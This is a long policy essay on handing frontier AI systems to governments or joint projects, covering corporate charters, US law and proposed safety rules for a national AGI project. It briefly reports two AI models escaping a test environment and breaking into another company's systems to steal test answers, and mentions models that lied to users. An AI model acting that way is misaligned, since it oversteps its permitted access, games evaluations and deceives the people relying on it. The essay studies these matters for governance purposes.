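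In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that another year or two of progress at the established rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI. If he is right, Anthropic may already meet the timing condition in OpenAI's example of a trigger, though the two companies could still disagree about whether Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

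"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to lending computers or merging. OpenAI left the details to negotiation, so it could ask for conditions in return, as Britain did in 1943. It would face the same problem as Britain once it had handed over everything the other side needed. Competition law is another obstacle because regulators are suspicious of rivals that agree not to compete.

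A government project could qualify for assistance, because the charter refers to a "project", not a company. But OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and it defined its mission as benefiting all of humanity. A secret military programme would be hard to reconcile with those commitments. A civilian project that a legislature could effectively supervise would have a better claim to assistance, and an international project would probably have the best claim.

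### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Brockman, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the most advanced projects would need some degree of coordination. They suggested that major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of", or that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year.

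They also expected the world to need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Less capable models would be exempt. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Tracking computers and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could first follow some of its likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

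The joint project is the closest thing to a handover in OpenAI's published proposals, but it is described in only half a sentence. Altman and his colleagues did not explain who would own the weights, which governments would take part, or whether a company could refuse to join. The proposal for an inspectorate is much more detailed. Companies would keep doing the dangerous work and inspectors would check on them, an arrangement that the consultants of 1946 rejected for atomic energy. AI companies employ most of the people with enough expertise to inspect such work, so an inspectorate would have to hire from them or depend on them.

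Altman and his colleagues wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted they did not know how to arrange this. They argued against stopping development, because that would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

*OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) reports that the next month Altman recommended that countries such as India fund AI research to improve public services like health care. He was referring to this kind of research, not a larger national project, when he said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea".

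### Three answers in early 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. New Savanna (2026), a blog, reproduces the rest of his answer. He said it had always been his dream that people would collaborate as AGI came close, and that he sometimes talked about an international equivalent of CERN, where the world's best minds would take the final steps with scientific rigour and the involvement of all of society. This would transfer much more control than anything in OpenAI's charter, since Google DeepMind would no longer be building AGI for Google. But the question assumed that competitors would also pause, and Hassabis did not offer to go first.

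Amodei was more worried about who holds power. In an essay that month, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies as a danger directly after authoritarian governments. He said they control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people every day and could try to brainwash them. He thought the governance of AI companies deserved "a lot of scrutiny". In February he said he was uncomfortable with how power had accumulated in the industry almost overnight and by accident (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026).

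Lawfare quotes Amodei's advice to "intervene as surgically as possible", with companies acting voluntarily where they can and governments making rules that bind everyone where competition would otherwise put careful companies at a disadvantage. He did not conclude that the state should take over. He treats unchecked private control as illegitimate and unchecked state control as dangerous.

Altman gave a different answer a few weeks later, when he said on X that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that he doubted this would happen. He was answering questions about a contract OpenAI had just signed with the Pentagon, hours after the department blacklisted Anthropic (Fortune, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026).

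Altman's other remarks in the session help to explain why he might think so. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he believed an elected government should prevail over "unelected private companies", and was "terrified" of companies acting as if they had more power than the state. His argument rests on the legitimacy of an elected government, but in 2023 he had wanted people around the world to decide, and most of them cannot vote in the United States.

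Altman's deference also had limits. He pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, and called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". OpenAI can keep that pledge only while it controls its models, and a government project would take that control away.

### What remains of the charter's promise

OpenAI once presented the assist clause as one of its main safeguards. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause and the cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 removed the cap and turned the business into a more conventional for-profit company. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that the company also dropped "safely" from its mission statement.

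*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the new statement of principles OpenAI published in April 2026, does not mention stepping aside. Altman wrote that AI companies alone should not make the key decisions about AI. He expected "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old clause because it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead, but it is also vaguer because it has no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman added that the principles might change and promised to explain any changes openly.

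Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes from this that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the evidence. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Altman did not withdraw it in the new document. But that same month OpenAI (2026) named only the five new principles (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) as the guide to its work and its policy positions. OpenAI has neither revoked the promise nor repeated it, and a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

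Altman now argues for spreading AI widely instead of choosing the right owner. Desmarais quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to Tolkien's ring of power, which "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology so that nobody holds the ring. However, wide access to a finished model does not give people control over it. Even if a billion people used the model, OpenAI would still hold the weights and decide what to train next.

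### Calls for outside control in the summer of 2026

In June, Amodei went further than he had in January. He wanted the US government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and to have the power to block models that were too dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He thought even stricter rules might become necessary. Under this plan, Anthropic would keep its system and staff but lose the final say over release. Amodei wrote in the essay that governments' "grave powers" give them good reason to act slowly, but he feared AI was now moving too fast for that.

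In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would be much smaller than CERN and follow the example of FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. AI companies would pay for it and show it new models 30 days before launch, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog* notes that it would employ leading technical experts and answer to the US government.

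The proposal addresses the body's capacity better than its legitimacy. Industry money would let the body match the salaries experts can earn elsewhere, but would also make it depend on the companies it restrains. Other countries would be affected by decisions made under American supervision. China in particular would have little reason to trust those decisions, and its companies could keep developing AI during any slowdown.

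Two weeks later, on 28 July, employees of several competing companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They said society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ended with a single request, that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

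The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not ask the government to take over a company or a model. They also left open who would decide when to use the tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one, with support from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

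akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, adds the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a smaller company. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent, according to thezvi.

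An early count that thezvi quotes gives a sense of how widely the support spread within each company:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signatories | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and are rough. Most employees did not sign, but senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than staff overall. A government that took over a project would most need to keep these researchers.

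The statement followed an incident that shook confidence in private control. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Some critics thought the request was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" obscured the possibility of human extinction. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. But thezvi defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many people to sign, and it seems to have attracted signers who disagreed about how bad the situation was. Geoff Penington of OpenAI,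 who signed, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

Altman said the next day that he too had discussed a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The government was less receptive. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later that summer, "because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he feared nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Bessent was rejecting a pause, which the employees had not requested, but his answer suggests that a government given control over the pace of AI might speed it up rather than slow it down.

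Politicians more directly involved in regulating the companies were sceptical for another reason. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, told people to compare what AI companies say with what their lobbyists do, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws responded to the employees' request in a statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), which called on the companies to set up a pacing agreement among themselves immediately. The companies had been waiting for the government to make coordination possible, but these legislators thought the companies could start without it.

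### Who could authorise a transfer

A chief executive who wanted to hand over a system might not have the authority to do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts a company's board in charge of its business. Managers can normally agree to share test results or give a government early access. Selling all or nearly all of a company's assets requires approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the shares. Giving away a copy of the weights lies between the two, because the company could still use its own copy but might lose much of its value.

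OpenAI's restructuring gave a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. The Foundation could therefore install a board that favoured a transfer, or remove one that was about to make it. Such power is hard to use in practice. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week.

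Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees cannot hand over a model themselves, but they can choose a majority of the directors, who would make that decision. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which gives investors a way to resist a transfer they strongly oppose.

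Hassabis has the least formal power of the three leaders because Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. Alphabet's board would have to approve a transfer, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the shareholder votes. They would also have to agree to the international laboratory Hassabis hopes for.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom to put the public first than Alphabet's do. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty would help them defend a transfer in court, though probably not if the company received nothing in return. Investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion in April 2026, according to Desmarais, and would expect compensation.

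Forcing a company to make a transfer it once promised is much harder. The assist clause in OpenAI's charter is a public declaration that names no other party, so a rival project that asked for help would struggle to show that it had a contract. Under the law on public benefit corporations, mostly only shareholders with substantial stakes can sue over how a company balances competing interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the OpenAI Foundation as a charity and are better placed than a competitor to hold it to its purpose, but that purpose is broad enough to justify either keeping the system or giving it up.

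Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, is the most ambitious attempt to hold OpenAI to its founding promises. He sought up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the for-profit conversion, Bloomberg Government reports. Musk could point to his donations to the nonprofit, but somebody trying to enforce the clause that commits OpenAI to assist a rival would have no such connection. They would also have to persuade a judge that the rival was close to AGI, shared OpenAI's values and cared enough about safety.

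A company that wanted to bind itself could sign a contract with a named public body. The contract would specify what would trigger a transfer, which independent experts would judge whether the trigger had occurred, and what the company would hand over. The company's board and shareholders could approve it before the system exists and before anyone knows how much they would be giving up.

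## A US government project: the proposals, the legal powers and the state's capacity

American writers who want a public body to take control of the most capable AI usually mean their own government. Most of their proposals start from one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He set out this proposal in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and presented it mainly as a forecast. He expected the government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought it would never leave superintelligence to a start-up.

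### Who would hold the system

Aschenbrenner thought the military might employ AI researchers directly, but he considered a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government more likely. Its relationship with the Pentagon would resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. The leading developers would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. He left open who would formally own the weights, but the state would guard them and government officials would be in command. Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project, so he suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials of this one. After the most dangerous period, the companies could return to civilian products, much as Boeing drew on its bomber work to build the 707 airliner.

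Close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, would pool talent and supply chains with the United States, on the model of the Quebec Agreement. A wider group of countries would give up building their own superintelligence in return for its peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them. The Quebec Agreement is an awkward model because the US Congress overrode it within three years, and an ally that knew this history would ask for a treaty.

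Aschenbrenner worried most about theft. He thought a private company probably could not protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence made them its top target. The company's safety precautions would then matter little, because the thieves would be running the system too. He also argued that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. In his view, courts, elections and military norms had restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed when first tested. He wrote that he was "not confident" a government project would be competent, but he thought leaving the job to start-ups would be worse.

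The idea gained official backing in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The companies would stay private and become contractors. The recommendation is closer to a procurement policy than to the original Manhattan Project, and it does not specify who would hold the weights, who would command the programme or what allies would do.

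Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, gave much more practical detail in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project because it has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. The developers would build the system as its partners. Private investors would keep funding more capable models in return for profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight.

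Harris and Harris took nuclear weapons command as their starting point for commanding the AI system, since it has to balance speed, secrecy and democratic accountability. They wanted rules to stop any one person from using the AI system unchecked, including a ban on querying a highly persuasive model alone. Allies would share the benefits, but Harris and Harris gave them no part in command. They ruled out cooperation with China until technology could verify that it was keeping its promises.

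Their project would also have a military purpose from the start, because it would carry out offensive operations against Chinese AI work. They accepted that China would notice the project from its energy use, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. They thought China would do much the same to a private company that got close to superintelligence. That may be true of espionage, but a US government project that sabotaged Chinese data centres would give China an additional reason to retaliate.

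By 2026 people were proposing nationalisation for quite different reasons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. The proposal aims to preserve a public benefit and does not depend on an AI race. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned other technology executives in June that people who wanted to nationalise the AI companies had the momentum.

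The government had done far less. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The order did not give the department control over any developer's models.

### What the law allows

A voluntary transfer would need the least new legislation, because a contract can settle who holds the weights, who may use them and what the government pays. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president set up voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies acting under these agreements have a defence against antitrust suits. This could help developers that are willing to merge or share research but fear antitrust enforcement.

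Title I of the same act lets the president compel companies. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, examined its reach in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written when the defence secretary was threatening to use it against that company. The administration apparently dropped the threat within days, according to Lawfare. One well-established power lets the president put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. An AI company would have to serve the government first, but with the same product everyone else gets.

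The disputed powers go further. The president can require a company to accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested.

The government's legal case depends largely on whether it wants something the company already makes. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government if it demanded an existing model without the usual contractual limits on its use. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend because it looks like an order for a new product, and by default companies may refuse orders for items they do not supply. A developer that sells access to its models but has never sold their weights could similarly argue that the weights are not a product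 it supplies. Forced retraining could also violate the company's right to free speech if courts treat training decisions as a form of editing.

The government may find it easier to take control of computing power than of model weights. A footnote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* raises the possibility that the president could direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a leading model. The companies would keep their owners and staff but lose the means to compete. The president can control a material's distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. Advanced AI chips might well pass that test, though a court could still object to the purpose of the controls.

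The act originally allowed the president to take property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They apparently remained in force after that date, since Trump invoked the act on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

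Congress may soon narrow Title I. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 but limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the president can currently use these powers whenever he thinks national defence requires it. Under the bill, a president would probably have to declare an emergency before commandeering AI services, which would at least make the decision public.

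Outright seizure would need a new statute. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A statute could also do things an emergency order can't, such as set a chain of command that outlasts one president. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did this for the atomic bomb, though the government already owned the bomb.

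Congress would also have to provide the money. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government owes "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually measure this by market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. The government might owe a large sum even if it took only a copy of the weights, because much of the company's value depends on nobody else having them.

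Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). By April investors valued it at about $800 billion, so waiting two months to buy the company could have doubled the price. At the April valuation, buying just this one of the leading developers would cost more than 25 times the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all its Defense Production Act activities in fiscal year 2027, and roughly half of what Congress appropriates each year in discretionary spending.

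Harris and Harris would avoid a purchase by giving investors a share of the project's profits. The plan in Schneier on Security would be cheaper still, since the government would step in only once the companies' market value was low. That plan is least likely to apply when a transfer matters most, because a company that investors believe is about to build transformative AI will be expensive.

### Rules for a project that might have to stop

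*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, examines how to reduce the dangers if the US government took direct control of AGI development. It takes no position on whether a national project is a good idea. The abstract mentions four priorities for the project, but the text contains only three: to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to keep open the option of giving up the race, and to plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. The second conflicts with the Commission's recommendation of a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

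She then proposed seven safety features. The first, information escalation, is meant to keep leaders from hearing about a problem too late. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any capability on a list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which US agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous while someone else argued their case.

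The second feature is a set of pause protocols, which would let staff act on warnings. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker can on a Toyota production line, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project would also have checkpoints before and after a model's initial training, before its internal use, and before it received new permissions. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that it was safe to continue.

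The third feature is a civilian board of technical experts to judge those arguments, because project leaders under pressure to finish would be too lenient. Congress would make the board's decisions binding, and a model could pass a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board approved. The scientists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945 had no such power. The board would rule only on technical safety, and other officials would decide how to use AI against adversaries.

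The fourth feature, audit and risk monitoring, deals with safety measures that appear to work but conceal a deeper failure. Internal auditors would look for flaws in the project's methods. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it.

A project may also take reckless risks if it overestimates its rivals, as the Manhattan Project overestimated Germany. To prevent this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed an intelligence and planning division separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams would have a motive to exaggerate foreign progress. The division would also prepare for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of the weights or an attempted coup by people inside the project.

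The sixth feature is a verification project, probably in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Without it, the United States might decide that AGI was too dangerous to build but have no way to check whether China had stopped too. Researchers would develop verification methods, such as chips that block forbidden computations. One early study estimated that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted work.

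Finally, the project would need a plan for automated research, because AI systems that improve other AI systems could work faster than people can supervise them. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. The project would set a fixed limit on how much AI systems could speed up research and decide in advance what authority it would never give them.

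A private company could adopt many of these measures now, but a government project could apply one set of thresholds without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than people, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepted that her rules would delay AGI until somebody did. A president who had founded the project to beat China would be under great pressure to waive those rules. She modelled the board on an existing nuclear safety board, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so a determined president with a friendly Senate could gradually fill it with members who would give the approvals the president wanted.

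### Whether the government could run it

The federal government has been slow even to use AI. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, found that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the gap was widening. She blamed scarce technical talent, slow procurement, old computer systems and incentives that punish officials for trying something new. Civilian agencies showed signs of progress, more than doubling the number of AI uses they disclosed between 2023 and 2024. Using AI takes different skills from developing it, but an agency that struggles to buy ordinary AI tools is unlikely to be ready to supervise a system that automates research.

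The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. A president who wanted a department that could adopt a transformative system quickly would therefore be drawn to the military, however strong the case for civilian control. Vaintrob also warned that slow adoption now makes rushed adoption more likely later, because agencies in a crisis would cut corners on testing and security. A national project that began after a frightening incident would start under those conditions.

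Federal pay makes the gap hard to close. Most federal employees cannot earn much above $197,000, and Trump plans to freeze most federal workers' pay at 2026 levels in January 2027 (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*). Leading AI researchers earn several times as much, largely in shares. A joint venture could avoid this problem by leaving researchers on private contracts, as Aschenbrenner and the Harrises both envisaged. But the officials overseeing them would still be on government pay and would need enough expertise to notice when a contractor was wrong.

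The main civilian body with that kind of expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. CAISI needs less money because testing models costs far less than building them, but an organisation of its original size could not run a national project. It could at most provide some of the first staff for a safety board.

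The case for a government project looks stronger on security, mainly because the companies' own security has been so poor. AI company insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the theft claim, but many of the weaknesses described in their report are mundane and plausible. A former special forces operator who inspected a data centre thought an attack costing under $20,000 could disable a vital component. The centre's security chief said repairs would take at least six months.

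Sabotage of this sort can also lead to theft. If an attack knocks out the secure data centre, the project has to stop work or move the weights somewhere less safe. Several teams had tentatively concluded that existing data centres could not meet the necessary standard. The government would therefore have nowhere suitable to keep a developer's weights if it received them next month. It would have to build new data centres, using some parts that only Chinese companies make.

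The government's own record of keeping secrets is uneven. In 2015 officials discovered that hackers, whom they linked to China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from the federal personnel office. A year later a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that it is unclear whether centralisation would improve security. A single project would have more resources and fewer systems to protect, but it might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

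The government's worst weakness is probably that its policies may not survive an election. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the information-gathering powers of the Defense Production Act to order developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A project that began in 2027 would face a presidential election the following year. A company can change its policies just as abruptly, as OpenAI has shown, but it does not have to replace its senior management on a fixed date.

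The budget is no steadier. A stopgap law keeps federal agencies' spending at fiscal-year 2026 levels until 11 December 2026 and blocks new defence production programmes (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). To protect their project from disruptions to funding, Harris and Harris recommended "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep until it is spent. Congress rarely grants this because annual budgets are one of its main ways of controlling the executive. No-year funding would make the project more competent but weaken one of the checks that make it legitimate.

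Only a government can collect intelligence on who is trying to steal the weights, prosecute spies, threaten retaliation against a state that attacks a data centre, and forbid other American companies to train dangerous models. Companies are better at recruiting researchers, raising money and changing direction when an experiment fails. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists who spoke to Harris and Harris, including people inside the government, thought the government would run the project poorly day to day. The Harrises would limit the government to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command.

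That division of labour makes sense, but it depends on what the supervisors can find out. Officials and researchers complained to Harris and Harris that some AI companies used their policy teams to filter what the government heard. The remedy they proposed, direct contact between officials and technical staff, would be useful with or without a national project.

### Control without a project

The government may never need a formal project. Taking over the leading developers would be expensive and disruptive because they have thousands of staff and ties to private investors, cloud companies and chip makers. In wartime, governments have relied on privately produced steel and electricity without owning the industries. The gradual tightening of government control that The Cairo Review predicts is more likely than a takeover, and much of it could happen through pressure applied in private.

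Government pressure can work even where the government's legal authority is doubtful. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, on the Defense Production Act: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". A company that expects to lose government business or spend years in court may give in before the government issues an order.

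Informal control requires less state capacity, since the companies keep their staff and go on running their systems, but it is much harder to defend as legitimate. Congress doesn't vote on it, the public may never learn the terms, and courts don't review demands that companies quietly accept. Officials can also gain a great deal of influence over a model without taking responsibility for its safety. A developer may therefore be better off with a published contract or a statute, even one that gives the government more power.

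Government control, formal or informal, makes AI safer only if the officials in charge understand the danger. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this more than he acknowledged. He imagined leaders having to decide whether to delay a training run for three months because of ambiguous test results, just as intelligence agencies reported that China had stolen the weights. A leader who thinks of AI mainly as a weapon will probably continue the run, and will have the power to make the companies comply. Hastings-Woodhouse warned that an incautious or insecure national project could damage national security more than leaving development in private hands.

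Before it transfers anything, a developer could ask whether the agency employs people who can find flaws in a safety case, and whether the law protects them if they report one. It could also ask whether the agency has ever stopped one of its own important programmes because its engineers said it was unsafe.

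## Whether one government project would be safer than several companies

If one company hands its system to the US government while its competitors carry on, the number of projects stays the same. It falls only if the government also absorbs or closes the others. In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute, asked whether the West would be safer with a single AGI project than with several. They defined a single project as one where only one body does pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Several companies working under strict rules would not qualify. They used "the West" to mean mostly the United States, because they expected no serious contenders outside the United States and China.

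Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that centralising AI development in one project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They were very unsure of this, and thought that anyone confident of the opposite was making a mistake.

### Racing at home and with China

A single project would have no domestic competitor and so less reason to rush. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that this would help much, because teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation can slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful. They may look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to improve their reputations, or build safer products because customers want them.

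Customers have done little so far to push companies toward safety. One commenter in the discussion among Forethought's readers wrote that companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that many people, including the commenter, switched to them anyway because they were more capable. A defender of multiple projects accepted the point but doubted that an ordinary government project would have done better. Regulation has also been slow. In July 2026 the companies' employees were still asking the government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

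The effect of a single project on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. Pooling all the West's computing power in one project could speed up American development now. That might reduce racing at the most dangerous stage, because a country that is far ahead can slow down. But China might centralise too, and might do it faster. It might also try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And it would be politically hard to stop a project founded to beat China, even with a comfortable lead. Hadshar and Davidson called the overall effect unclear, though their best guess was that racing between the two countries would get worse.

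They also expected a single project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive, which they counted as a disadvantage. One commenter thought the slowdown would be massive and was the most important consideration. The commenter cited nuclear fusion, where many small projects learned quickly in the 1960s until funding went mostly to one design, the tokamak, and progress became very slow. Another commenter blamed the delay on a lack of materials and electronics, in which case centralisation may have resulted from the difficulty rather than caused it.

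If bureaucracy slowed a government project, researchers would have more time to work on alignment, but their safety work would slow down too. A deliberate pause is more useful, and a single project could manage one more easily. If its researchers saw early signs that a model was deceiving them, fewer people would have to agree to a pause, and they could investigate without a domestic competitor overtaking them.

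### Theft

A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to attack. But thieves also look for careless or disloyal employees, and a national project might have more of them. In Hadshar and Davidson's example, three companies have 100 employees each. If the government merged them and then hired enough people to beat China, the merged project might have 1,000.

A commenter argued that several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them, and illustrated this with made-up numbers. In the example, a foreign state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three companies, it has to divide its effort and may be less interested in stealing weights, so its chance against each falls to 33 per cent. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. To match the single project, the companies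 would each have to reduce the chance of theft to about 21 per cent.

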